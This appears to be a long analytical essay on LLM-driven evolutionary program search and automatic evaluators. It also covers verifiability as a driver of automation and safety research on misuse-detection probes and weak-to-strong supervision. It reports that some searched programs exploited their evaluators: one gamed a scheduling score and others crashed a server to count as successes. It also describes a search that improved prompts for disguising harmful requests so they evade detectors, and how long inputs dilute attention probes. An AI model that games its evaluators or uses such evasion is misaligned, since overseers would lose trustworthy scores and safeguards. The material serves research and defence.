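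The uncertainty inequality, where every method reached the same value, shows how the setup can limit a search. The evaluator accepted only functions built from four standard polynomials, and the methods had probably found the best such function. When Gideoni and colleagues allowed eight polynomials and rescaled them to avoid numerical errors, all three methods they ran reached 0.3482 on the same $20 budget. AlphaEvolve's search had lowered the published bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521, so the new formulation gained about 20 times as much. Narrowing the search space by capping the radius of each circle at 0.1 worsened the results, and all three methods ended at 2.514.

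Gains from hints in the prompt can also be mistaken for gains from a better search. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing includes the best known score and advice on the arrangement and the choice of optimiser. With this prompt, ShinkaEvolve found its best packing in all three runs, compared with one run in three with the short prompt. Yet the same hints made both baselines do worse, perhaps because they were written to correct ShinkaEvolve's typical mistakes. Giving every method the same prompt therefore does not guarantee a fair comparison.

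### The case for more elaborate search

The kissing number result is the most obvious objection to Gideoni and colleagues' argument. AlphaEvolve's 593 is far above the 438 that either baseline reached, so low-budget sampling doesn't match it on every problem. AlphaEvolve's larger budget and extra expert knowledge could explain some of the difference, but in its own ablation, AlphaEvolve also did worse on this problem without evolution. Gideoni and colleagues also ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, so its typical performance is uncertain.

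*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, a larger comparison from IBM, tested three evolutionary systems against independent sampling on five tasks, with 40 runs of 200 iterations for each combination of system and task. One evolutionary proposal used about as many tokens as six independent samples, because its prompt includes earlier programs. When sampling got the same number of tokens, evolution's advantage was 5% or less in 12 of the 15 combinations. It was 23% to 28% in the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, which asks for points placed so that the smallest triangle between any three of them is as large as possible. On this problem, further edits to a good program keep improving the result.

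These margins are lower bounds, because when the comparison stopped, evolution was still improving and sampling had nearly levelled off. Whether the comparison is made at equal candidates or equal tokens also matters less than the paper suggests. After the researchers removed programs that exploited the evaluators, evolution's average advantage was 9% at equal numbers of candidates and 7% at equal tokens. The largest correction came from removing a program that scored five times the baseline but scheduled only 3 of 300 transactions. When a candidate takes hours to evaluate, sampling's extra attempts add a lot of evaluation time, so comparing equal numbers of candidates is fairer.

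Evolution did better in *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026), a study of programs that divide up a mobile network's capacity. Each method had ten runs of 64 proposals. The evolutionary searches kept improving, while prompting alone improved little after the first few proposals.

Even where evolution helps, a much simpler version may be enough. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) kept only the best program so far and asked a fixed model for hundreds of edits to it at a time. In under five hours on eight GPUs, this method set a record for packing 26 circles, though it beat the previous record only in the ninth significant digit. It also beat AlphaEvolve's bound on Erdős's minimum overlap problem, but not its result on sums and differences of sets. On circle packing, it did better than always editing the original program, so selection still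 mattered.

In *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026) compared 30 setups with this keep-the-best search as the baseline, on 12 combinations of model and problem. The best setup edited a random earlier program 20% of the time and the best program otherwise. Its advantage over the baseline was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for having tried 30 setups. The full OpenEvolve design ranked last. Variety between setups did help. Starting 12 runs with different setups and dropping the weaker ones along the way gave an average score of 85.8%, compared with 84.4% for five full runs of the baseline.

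*The Little Scientist* (Smith, 2026) reports a similar result from a preregistered test of its own system, which makes an agent write hypotheses and predictions before each edit. On a task of finding patterns in DNA, the full system did worse than blind sampling and used seven to eight times as many tokens. A plain loop that showed the model only the problem, the interface and its last attempt did best.

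The studies by Beck, Gupta and their colleagues used open-weight models, and Gupta's runs had at most 1,600 attempts each. An elaborate database may need longer runs to help. In ThetaEvolve's tests, a larger database helped only after about 20,000 candidates. But for short runs, keeping the best program is a sensible default, and anything more complicated needs evidence that it helps on the task at hand.

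### What the edits changed

Final scores can't show whether a search found new ideas or only adjusted old ones. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) examined the edits. They recorded 121 runs of 100 iterations each, using OpenEvolve, GEPA, EvoX and ShinkaEvolve on six mathematical problems and ten programming-contest problems. A language model sorted the edits into nine overlapping types. One of the researchers labelled 200 edits without seeing the model's labels, and the two sets of labels matched exactly for 74.5% of those edits.

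Changes to constants were the most common type of edit, but the types most likely to raise the score were rarer. The odds of an improvement were 3.58 times as high for edits that added or removed an external library, 1.61 times as high for edits that made the same computation more efficient, and 1.55 times as high for edits that replaced a core part of the algorithm. The figure for libraries is the least certain, because it is based on 104 edits and this was the only type the model did not label reliably. Changes to constants were still 1.32 times as common among edits that set a new best score as among edits in general.

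The searches also re-added code they had already deleted. In a typical run, about 30% of added lines restored lines that an earlier edit in the same line of descent had deleted, usually about five iterations before. One run changed a cooling rate from 0.99992 to 0.99988, later changed it back, and then repeated both changes. The paper's main text describes the restored lines as identical to the deleted ones, but the count defined in its appendix also includes lines that return with different numbers and changes to comments or spacing. The share of exact restorations may therefore be lower than 30%.

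To measure how much of a gain came from tuning constants, Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 programs from the middle of runs and kept their structure fixed. A language model picked out the adjustable constants, typically six per program, and a standard optimiser tried 24 combinations of values. This improved 22 of the programs. The researchers compared 15 of these tuned programs with the best score from the whole run, and 13 matched or beat it. In the most extreme case, the run had ended at 0.521, and tuning one of its intermediate programs gave 0.886.

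Some of the search was still needed, because the language model had to write the structure that the optimiser tuned. This suggests using the search to look for new structures and an ordinary optimiser to set the constants with a fraction of the compute.

Luck also played a part in the breakthroughs. For each of 36 programs that had set a new best score, the researchers gave a model the original prompt ten more times. The new programs were almost never identical to the original and, in the median case, scored 76% as high.

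Pelleriti and colleagues rescored 30 runs on the contest problems, using private tests that the search had never used. In nine runs, the final program scored higher than the seed on the public tests but lower on the private ones. Most of these losses were small, but three exceeded 200 rating points. On one problem, OpenEvolve gained 1,606 points on the private tests, while ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610.

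### Selecting from noise

A search can report an improvement even when none of its candidates is better than the others. Suppose it times 2,500 equally fast kernels once each, and the timing errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1%. An error that makes a kernel look at least 3.5% faster occurs about once in 4,300 measurements, so there is a 44% chance of at least one among 2,500. On average, the best measurement would show a speedup of about 3.5%, all of it due to timing error.

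Averaging several runs of each candidate reduces this error. The table shows the expected false gain when all candidates are equally good and each run has 1% noise.

| Candidates | 1 run each | 4 runs each | 25 runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 100 | 2.5% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| 2,500 | 3.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| 100,000 | 4.4% | 2.2% | 0.9% |

Timing all 2,500 kernels 25 times each takes 62,500 timings. It is much quicker to time only the winner another 25 times and discard its original score. The new average has no selection bias and a standard error of 0.2%. But if the winner wasn't really the fastest kernel, this won't find a faster one. A reasonable compromise is to time the top 100 again, 25 times each, choose the best using only the new scores, and then estimate its speed from 25 fresh timings. This takes 5,025 timings, including the first round.

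Real candidates differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is usually genuine. If true quality also follows a normal distribution, with standard deviation τ, and the noise has standard deviation σ, the genuine share of the lead after k runs of each candidate is on average

τ² / (τ² + σ²/k).

When the noise is as large as the real differences, half of the lead is genuine after one run, 80% after four and 90% after nine.

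The scaffold experiment by Gideoni and colleagues probably shows this effect. Each search scored its scaffolds on 30 competition questions from 2024, asked three times each. The researchers estimate that reducing the standard deviation of a score to 0.5 percentage points would take more than 60 repetitions, which implies a standard deviation of at least about 2.2 points with three repetitions. The best of 50 equally good scaffolds would then score about 5 points too high. On the 2025 questions, accuracy fell by more than 10 points for every scaffold that a search had chosen, but by only about 5 points for a fixed scaffold that asks the model several times and takes the most common answer. Harder questions could explain the 5-point drop common to both, and selection from noise could explain much of the additional drop for the chosen scaffolds. The fixed scaffold also beat all of the chosen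 ones on the 2025 questions.

Repeating the test doesn't correct for luck in the choice of test cases. A program that happens to suit a public test will get the same inflated score every time, so the winning program also needs a held-out test.

### Judging a published claim

Few papers report enough to rule out these alternatives. *Lineage Is Memory* (2026) cites an audit by Yang and Shi of 27 self-improving systems for recommendation and ranking. None had run a random search with the same budget or reported how much its results varied between sessions on a sealed test. A reader can check a claim in this order:

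1. Equal budget. If the claim is that one search method beats another, both should have spent the same amount on whatever costs most. That means tokens when evaluation is cheap, and evaluations when each takes hours. In the IBM study, a proposal cost 23,000 tokens on average with OpenEvolve and 34,000 with a related system, AdaEvolve, so equal numbers of proposals gave AdaEvolve about 1.5 times the compute.

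2. Strongest baseline. A new program should face the best existing one, with all its fast settings turned on. A new search method should face a keep-the-best search with the same model, search space and background knowledge, and a standard optimiser that tunes the constants of an intermediate program.

3. Repeated runs. The best of several runs rises with the number of runs, so a best-of-five result needs a best-of-five comparison. Gupta and colleagues drew five baseline runs at random, took the best, and repeated this 100,000 times to see how often the baseline would match the new method by chance. Single runs can reverse a ranking. When Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, compared three systems on a data-transfer problem, EvoX came last on the average of single runs and first on the best of 40.

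4. Held-out test. The final program should run on cases that played no part in the search or in choosing the winner. If the team tries several finalists on those cases and reports the best, it needs another fresh set.

5. End-to-end gain. The claim should give the change in the whole job, not only a component's speedup.

6. Total cost. This includes model fees, evaluations, failed runs and the time people spent on the evaluator. A search that costs $50,000 and makes a job 1% cheaper takes five years to pay for itself if the job costs $1 million a year, and 18 days if it costs $100 million.

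## Why tasks with cheap, exact checks automate first

Matrix algorithms, kernels and scheduling rules are very different, but in all three cases a program can score each candidate without waiting for a person. Some researchers see this as a general pattern and expect AI to take over tasks roughly in order of how easy the results are to check.

*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), by the AI researcher Jason Wei, is the best-known statement of this view. Under his "verifier's law", the ease of training AI on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is", and AI will solve every task that is "possible to solve and easy to verify". Wei lists five properties that make a task verifiable: people agree on what a good solution is, a solution can be checked in seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the results correlate closely with solution quality, and solutions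 can be ranked. His main example is AlphaEvolve. He expects that within a few years AI will solve any solvable problem that has all five properties.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar argument a few months later in *Verifiability* (2025). Ordinary software automated tasks that programmers could specify step by step, such as bookkeeping. He argues that neural networks automate tasks that people can verify, because a network can practise them. To practise a task, the network must be able to start again, make many attempts efficiently and receive an automatic reward for each one.

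### How a check helps

Cook (2024) points out in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* that an AI system's mistakes are tolerable when checking an answer is far easier than finding one. Evolutionary search depends on easy checking because most of its candidates are no better than their parents.

The same check can supply the reward for training the model, as in ThetaEvolve. A check used for training doesn't have to be available when people use the model. Kim's *rethinking verifiability* distinguishes coding tasks that come with their own tests from competition mathematics, where a developer needs an answer key to mark the answers. Someone with a new problem has no key, but may still benefit from what the model learned on problems that had one.

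If the check is exact, people can accept a result without an expert's review. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, where no researcher can personally verify every result. A proof written in Lean removes much of the work of checking.

Finally, developers put more effort into tasks where progress can be measured, because others compare their models by benchmark scores. Wei notes that nearly all the popular AI benchmarks of the past ten years have the first four of his properties. This also biases the evidence for his law, because progress on a task without a benchmark is easy to overlook.

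### The cost of one success

A simple model shows how much the check matters. Suppose each proposal costs g, each check costs v, and a share p of proposals succeed. If attempts are independent, one success takes 1/p attempts on average and costs

(g + v) / p.

A cheaper check lowers v, and training on checked attempts raises p.

Checking can cost far more than proposing. In PaperBench, a 2025 benchmark in which AI systems try to reproduce machine-learning papers, experts needed dozens of hours to grade one attempt. According to The Decoder's *LLMs struggle to match human researchers in paper replication test* (2025), expert grading cost thousands of dollars per attempt, while a language model could do it for $66. The table uses $3,000 for the expert and $66 for the model, along with assumed prices of $1 for a proposal and $10,000 for a person to do the task. For now, every check is assumed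 to be exact.

| Check | Cost of a check | Cost per success if 1% succeed | Cost per success if 50% succeed | Success rate needed to beat the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic test | $0.01 | $101 | $2.02 | 0.01% |
| Language model | $66 | $6,700 | $134 | 0.67% |
| Expert | $3,000 | $300,100 | $6,002 | 30% |

A model that fails 99 times in 100 still saves a lot of money if an automatic test checks its work, but if experts have to review it, the model must succeed almost a third of the time to save any. The same model can therefore be ready to automate one task and useless for another, even if it succeeds equally often at both.

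Errors in the check can matter even more than its price. If good attempts pass with probability a and bad ones with probability b, the share of accepted attempts that are really good is

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

The PaperBench grader agreed with people 83% of the time. Suppose a grader misgrades 17% of good attempts and 17% of bad ones, and 100 of 10,000 attempts are good. It passes 83 good attempts and 1,683 bad ones, so fewer than one in 20 accepted attempts are good. Sending every accepted attempt to the $3,000 expert would bring the cost per success to about $72,000. That is a quarter of the cost of expert review alone, but about 700 times the cost with the exact automatic test.

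If half the attempts were good, 83% of those the same grader passed would be good. A check is useful by itself only if it passes bad attempts much less often than the model produces good ones. Exact checks therefore matter most on hard problems, where good attempts are rare.

Spending more money can't always remove the delays caused by slow checks. The 15 successive edits behind AlphaEvolve's matrix routine would need 15 minutes of checking at a minute per check, but 15 weeks at a week per check, however many machines ran in parallel. Wei gives the example of a new diet, which takes a moment to propose but years to test.

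The model leaves out two opposing effects. p rises as a search builds on its best candidates, and b rises if the search learns to exploit the evaluator.

### Large software projects

Some of the most direct evidence for the claim comes from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (April 2026). He compares tasks by time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI system completes half the time. For software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, he estimates that the horizon in March 2026 was between a month and several years, about 20 times as long as on the standard tasks of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. He had expected it to be four times as long. On ordinary tasks inside AI companies, he thinks the horizon is a third to a half as long as on METR's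 tasks.

The AI can write its own tests and keep changing the program until they pass, so it can usually recover from mistakes. Greenblatt tried this on two software projects that he thinks would take people between 3 and 30 years. The AI did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, though the code quality was low. A third task, improving an already well-optimised piece of AI research, was also easy to check, but the AI made only between a few days' and just over a week's progress. It spent most of its time on small adjustments and was poor at finding and choosing ideas. Easy checking evidently helps much less when small steps don't lead to the solution.

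Greenblatt also separates tasks that a model can check while it works from tasks that only its developer can check during training. He thinks models do far better on the first group than on the second, and only slightly better on the second than on tasks that are hard to check at all. If he is right, the chance to discard and repair bad work matters more than the training signal. These are one researcher's estimates, based on a few tasks that he doesn't name. Some of the projects may also be long only because they contain many small, separate jobs.

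There is a similar gap between benchmarks and company data. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark are 41 and 33 times as long. Naam attributes this partly to benchmarks favouring tasks that a program can mark. But METR's times are for generally skilled programmers, and specialists may be up to ten times as fast. A tenfold difference could explain most of the gap, leaving a factor of three or four for checkability and the other ways real work is messier.

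### Success rates at OpenAI

OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), allows a more detailed test. From March to October, the share of research tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The table gives the rates by kind of work, and its last column suggests a way to check each kind. The rates for technical questions and environments come from a Russian article about the report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

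| Task | Success rate | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | compare the agent's account with the run's records |
| Answering technical questions | 72% | try the answer |
| Launching training runs | 35% | see whether the run starts with the right settings |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% | look for flaws that a model could exploit |
| Writing code that serves models to users | 25% | run tests, then measure speed under real traffic |

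Checkability doesn't explain this order well. Serving code comes last even though it has tests and timings. The broader categories in TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (2026) show a similar pattern, with 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. If checkability alone determined the order, code would rank above communication.

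The comparison counts less against the claim than it seems to, because a quick unit test covers only part of what serving code has to do. The rest shows up when many machines handle real requests. Greenblatt notes that this kind of software is hard to build in small steps. The tasks may also differ in length. If most messages take a person 20 minutes and most serving changes take a day, that difference would account for much of the gap.

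The standard of success may differ too. A summary with a subtle mistake can pass as finished, while broken code fails visibly, so weak checks can inflate the success rate of the tasks that are hardest to check. In OpenAI's first *Research acceleration* report (September 2026), an AI classifier judged the outcomes, and the company left out tasks whose outcome it could not determine. Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate, and Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that changes in this choice may explain part of the rise since March.

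A task's success rate also differs from how much of it is automated. If attempts are independent, a 25% success rate means an average of four attempts per success, which may be acceptable when tests reject failures with little effort. OpenAI says its model GPT-5.6 Sol helped improve the serving software and cut serving costs by 20%, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday* (2026).

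*How OpenAI's Performance Factory keeps ChatGPT fast* (2026) describes how the company has also automated much of the search for slowdowns in ChatGPT. An alert starts an agent, which looks for the cause and proposes a fix. An engineer reviews the fix, and after deployment another agent measures whether the speed has returned to normal. In just over three months, the system tracked more than 1,700 investigations and found the root cause in over 600, or about 35%. The system is useful even at that rate because the final measurement shows when a fix didn't work.

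The work that researchers rarely delegate fits the claim better. In the September report, very little of what agents wrote was high-level planning. Infobae reports that OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the core ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some researchers had developed ideas with Codex, the company's coding agent. Research directions are hard to check quickly, since one may take months to prove good or bad. But models may also just be worse at choosing directions, and these data can't distinguish the two explanations.

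### Mathematics without formal proofs

Many of the 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model that OpenAI released on October 6, 2026 had no formal proof, although Lean offers an exact check that would seem to make mathematics an ideal case for automation. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* (2026) reports that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems and that the manuscripts form 372 families of related results. In mid-October, about 42% of the main results had a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026) reports that each result used, on average, as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

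Most of these results therefore came out before anyone had a machine-checked proof of them, so AI can do research mathematics without a formal check of each result. Checks may still have helped indirectly, if training on problems with known answers taught the model skills that carry over to open ones. An ordinary written proof is also much easier to judge than an essay, because mathematicians agree on what makes a proof valid and the model can look for mistakes in its own steps. Checking a written proof is nearly exact, but slow and laborious.

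The work of checking now falls on the people who decide which proofs to accept. In First Proof, a set of ten unpublished research problems from early 2026, AI systems confidently offered proofs of all ten, and two survived expert review, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* (2026). Models have improved a great deal since then, but people still have to review their proofs. Within a day of the October release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error, the kind of mistake that Lean catches, and Techno-Science reports that it revised 14 others.

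Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) describes a longer delay. On October 26 OpenAI announced that its model had proved the existence of Yang-Mills theory, a framework in particle physics. It held back the 1,147-page proof while five physicists satisfied themselves that it was correct. The article also describes a case where a formal proof still left work for reviewers. OpenAI's solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, came with a Lean proof, but a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof and the paper use different arguments. Hansen thinks the Lean version solves the problem, so mathematicians can rely on that result, but they still have to work out whether the paper's argument is right.

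In mathematics, then, AI learned to produce proofs before exact checking was routine, while accepting them is quick only where such a check exists.

### First, but not only

Models also do much work that no program can grade. OpenAI's *AI as a Scientific Collaborator* (January 2026) reports that about 1.3 million people a week use ChatGPT for advanced science and mathematics, including reading, summarising and writing. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* (2026), experts rated GPT-5.2's work as good as or better than a human expert's about 71% of the time on GDPval, a test of professional tasks from 44 occupations. The tasks included tax returns and slides for a client.

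This fits the cost model. When 70% of drafts are good enough, a user needs about 1.4 drafts on average. The user's judgement is inexact, but rejecting a bad paragraph takes only seconds. Advice is harder to explain this way, because people may learn only much later whether it was good, if ever. Its popularity shows that people will use AI without a reliable check, but not that the advice is right.

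Neither Wei nor Karpathy says that AI can automate only what people can check. Karpathy expects the rest to depend on imitation, or on skills that happen to carry over from other tasks. Writing and advice are counterexamples to the claim that AI automates only checkable tasks, but not to the claim that it automates them first. A counterexample to the second claim would be a hard-to-check task that AI mastered before an easily checked task of similar difficulty. OpenAI's figures of 69% for communication and 25% for serving code would qualify if the two kinds of task were equally long and the company judged them equally strictly.

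There are also easily checked tasks that models were slow to master. R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index* (2026) reports that the best model read analogue clocks correctly 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people. Newer models may have closed this gap, but it lasted well after models began winning gold medals in mathematics. Wei's prediction of a few years is easier to test than his law. The law covers only tasks that are "possible to solve", so its defenders can dismiss such examples by saying that an unsolved task wasn't yet possible.

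### Rival explanations

Abundant training data could also explain much of the order in which tasks automate. The internet holds vast amounts of code, mathematics and ordinary prose, but far fewer records of how experts decide what to work on. Data explains models' success at writing prose better than checkability does, but it explains their success with Meta's MTIA kernels less well, because the models that wrote those kernels had no code for that chip in their training data.

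Task length also matters, as OpenAI's figures show, and many easily checked tasks are short. But Greenblatt's projects were both long and easy to check, and the AI made months of progress on them. Unless those projects were collections of short tasks, length can't fully explain which tasks automate first.

Commercial value attracts data, staff and computing power to a task, which may explain why coding improved quickly and clock reading didn't. But it doesn't explain why agents do so badly on serving code, which is worth a great deal to OpenAI, or why AI has solved so many pure mathematics problems that have no obvious commercial use.

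Causation may also run the other way, with tasks becoming checkable once models are good enough at them. The LessWrong post *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* (2026) asked 12 models to reproduce a published experiment in which two programs argue over the identity of a handwritten digit. Almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed as a whole, but scores on a list of 14 requirements had been improving since GPT-3.5. The earliest attempts were so poor that there would have been nothing to check, so in 2023 the task would have looked unverifiable. This is only one task, with three attempts per model, but it suggests being careful about calling a task uncheckable because today's attempts at it are bad.

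Wei points out that people can make a hard-to-check task easy to check by writing an answer key or a thorough set of tests. Alperen Keles, a programmer, doubts that two people would write the same tests for the same system. If companies write tests first for the work they most want to automate, the more valuable tasks will also tend to be easier to check, and a simple comparison between tasks won't separate the effect of value on automation from the effect of checkability.

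### Data that would separate them

AI companies could settle much of this with records they probably already keep. They could compare tasks that take people about the same time and publish success rates for each type, which would remove most of the effect of task length. People who haven't seen the results could rate how easily and reliably someone can check each task. The companies could also report the full cost of each accepted result, including failed attempts and hours of human review, because success rates don't include those costs.

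The effects of training data and exact checks are easiest to separate where one is plentiful and the other is missing. A newly invented programming language, for example, has exact tests but almost no existing code. If models with access to the tests learned the language quickly, the tests would be the reason, though any resemblance to older languages would make the result less clear.

An experiment could test how much agents benefit from checking their work as they go. OpenAI could take a few hundred serving-code tasks and give agents a realistic test cluster for a random half of them, keeping the model, time limit and computing budget the same for both halves. Engineers would judge all the results under real traffic. If the success rate were 60% with the cluster and 25% without it, the lack of a good check would have been the main obstacle. If the two rates were nearly the same, the main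 obstacle would be something else, perhaps the difficulty of understanding a large private codebase.

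## Safety research already run against an automatic score

In 2026 Google DeepMind and Anthropic published three projects in which AI systems worked on AI safety problems by trying to raise an automatic score. Only Google DeepMind's project, which used AlphaEvolve to improve misuse detectors, was evolutionary search in the strict sense. In its two projects, Anthropic gave coding agents a score and let them decide what to try next and whose work to build on, much as NVIDIA did with AVO.

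### Detectors that read a model's activations

AI companies try to spot users who ask a model for help with a cyberattack. A second language model can read every request, but this may double the cost of running the service. A cheaper detector is a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations, which are the lists of numbers the model computes for each token. The model computes these anyway, so the probe adds very little cost.

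*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that flag requests for cyberattacks sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Harmful requests can look like ordinary questions about security or code, so a probe that catches more attacks tends to raise more false alarms. The probes also have to work on inputs of up to a million tokens. Training on such long inputs cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, so the team trained mostly on short requests and hoped the probes would also work on long ones.

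A common design, the attention probe, didn't carry over. It learns to give each token a value v and a weight w, and in its simplest form it computes the weighted average

score = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ).

Suppose a harmful request has ten telltale tokens, each with 3,000 times the weight of an ordinary token. Those ten carry 97% of the total weight in a text of 1,000 tokens but only 3% in a text of a million, where the score depends mostly on harmless text. In the team's tests, the attention probe missed 88% of attacks hidden in long inputs.

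The researchers' own solution slides a ten-token window along the text, computes the weighted average inside each window and reports the highest. Adding harmless text can't dilute a harmful passage under this rule, though it gives the probe more chances to raise a false alarm.

They also gave the problem to AlphaEvolve, with the attention probe as the seed. The evaluator trained each candidate on short requests and measured several error rates. It multiplied each rate by a weight and took the largest result as the score. False alarms on ordinary requests had a weight of 200 and missed attacks a weight of 4, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% counted as much as missing 5% of attacks. False alarms need a high weight because attacks are very rare in real traffic.

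A single run scored about 2,500 designs. Early on, AlphaEvolve switched from an average to the highest token values, an idea the researchers had also had. The final design also uses the lowest values and adds learned gates that strengthen or weaken each signal. The table compares this design with the alternatives. The last column is a weighted error over nine test sets, and the other columns show three of those sets.

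| Detector | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless inputs | Known jailbreaks missed | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention probe (the seed) | 87.9% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 3.53% |
| AlphaEvolve's final design | 4.8% | 1.7% | 11.3% | 2.53% |
| Researchers' sliding window | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe trained on long inputs | 1.3% | 1.2% | 3.3% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as the detector | 6.1% | 0.7% | 8.7% | 2.04% |

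A jailbreak is a way of wording a harmful request so that a model's safeguards fail.

AlphaEvolve's design and the sliding window performed about equally well. Each was trained 100 times with different random starting values, or seeds, and the reported result is for the run that did best on validation data. When Kramár and colleagues simulated repeating this procedure, the sliding window beat AlphaEvolve's design 51% of the time. Both were clearly better than the original attention probe.

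The paper also reports that the search closed about half of the gap between the attention probe and perfect performance, but this figure weights missed attacks and false alarms as the search did. The team settled on the final measure after the search, and it gives missed attacks relatively more weight. On that measure, the fall from 3.53% to 2.53% closes 28% of the gap. The change in weighting may explain why AlphaEvolve's design has the lowest false-alarm rate on ordinary requests of any detector in the study, at 0.1%, but misses more of the known jailbreaks than the probe it started from.

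The test may also somewhat overstate how well AlphaEvolve's design works, because the search scored candidates partly on long inputs, which the researchers otherwise kept for testing. They doubt that this mattered much, since the design also did well on academic datasets with another model. But the plain attention probe did equally well on those datasets, where the test data resemble the training data, so those results can't show whether the gain on long inputs is real.

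### Noise, a crashed server and some advice

A probe's error depends partly on its random seed, and Kramár and colleagues believe that much of the early improvement in the score came from designs with lucky seeds, another case of selection from noise. The search's total gain was one percentage point, while picking the best of 100 seeds on validation data lowered a design's test error by 0.8 points on average, but by only 0.3 for the median design.

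In response, the team had the evaluator train each candidate with several seeds. To decide how much compute to use for this, they simulated a simplified search in which each program had a random true improvement and a random measurement error. Such a simulation takes almost no compute and can show beforehand whether a search is likely to select programs that scored well only because of measurement error.

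The team also used AlphaEvolve to improve the instructions for a language model that disguises harmful requests. They needed such requests to test the detectors. An attempt succeeded if it got past the detector and drew a harmful answer from the model. AlphaEvolve raised the success rate from 20% to 26%. In early runs, the evaluator counted a missing answer as a success, and some candidates produced requests so long that they crashed the server. Counting a missing answer as a failure removed the incentive to do this.

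Late in the run on detectors, the best programs began to include comments about ideas such as "Holographic Attention". Kramár and colleagues blame one of their prompts, which asked for a crazy idea that nobody else would think of. A prompt like this adds variety but makes the winning program harder for a person to understand, which is a drawback in a safety system.

Their main advice is to begin with a short run, compare its score with measures the search isn't optimising, find out why they differ, and only then start a longer run. They recommend the method for safety problems that people can express as one or a few numbers. They also warn that building a sound evaluator takes a lot of work, as mathematicians using AlphaEvolve found.

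### Teaching a strong model with a weak one

Anthropic's first project concerns how people could supervise AI systems that are better than they are at the work being supervised. People may one day have to do this, and there is no agreed way to do it. Researchers study a small version of the problem, called weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model stands in for the human supervisor. The weak model labels a set of examples, some of them wrongly, and a stronger model trains on those labels. The aim is for the stronger model to learn the task without copying the mistakes.

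The usual measure is performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy).

The ceiling is the accuracy the strong model reaches when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher gets 60% right and the ceiling is 80%, a student that gets 70% right has a PGR of 0.5. A student that only matches its teacher scores 0, and one that reaches the ceiling scores 1.

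*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, used a teacher with half a billion parameters and a student with four billion, both from the open-weight Qwen family. The task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and the best reached a PGR of 0.23.

In the main experiment, nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 worked on the same task in parallel for five days. Each had an isolated workspace and a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as reweighting the data. The agents could train models, share findings and code, and send predictions to a server that returned their PGR. After 800 agent-hours of work, the best method had a PGR of 0.97. The experiment cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

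One of the simpler methods trains the student first on the half of the examples where the teacher is most confident, then on all of them at a lower learning rate, and has a PGR of 0.68. A more elaborate method, with a PGR of 0.93, searches the student's activations for a signal that helps identify reliable labels. It then tests small random changes to the student's weights and moves the weights towards those that make the student's judgements more consistent. This last step is also a kind of evolution, but of a model's weights rather than of programs.

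The 0.97 probably overstates how good the best method is. The agents could request as many scores as they liked, so the "held-out" test set was part of the search, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that it worked as a validation set. The two researchers who tuned the older methods also had far less time. The comparison is therefore between a large, cheap effort by agents and a short one by people, and it can't show how their ideas compare at equal effort.

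### How well the methods transferred

As a better test, the researchers applied two methods that the agents had found on the chat task to new tasks, judging whether answers to mathematics problems and pieces of code are correct. They allowed themselves to retune the settings but not to change the methods. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, the latter still about twice the human-tuned result. The other method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. Wen and colleagues explain that this method relies on the strong model's own untrained guesses, which are much weaker for code.

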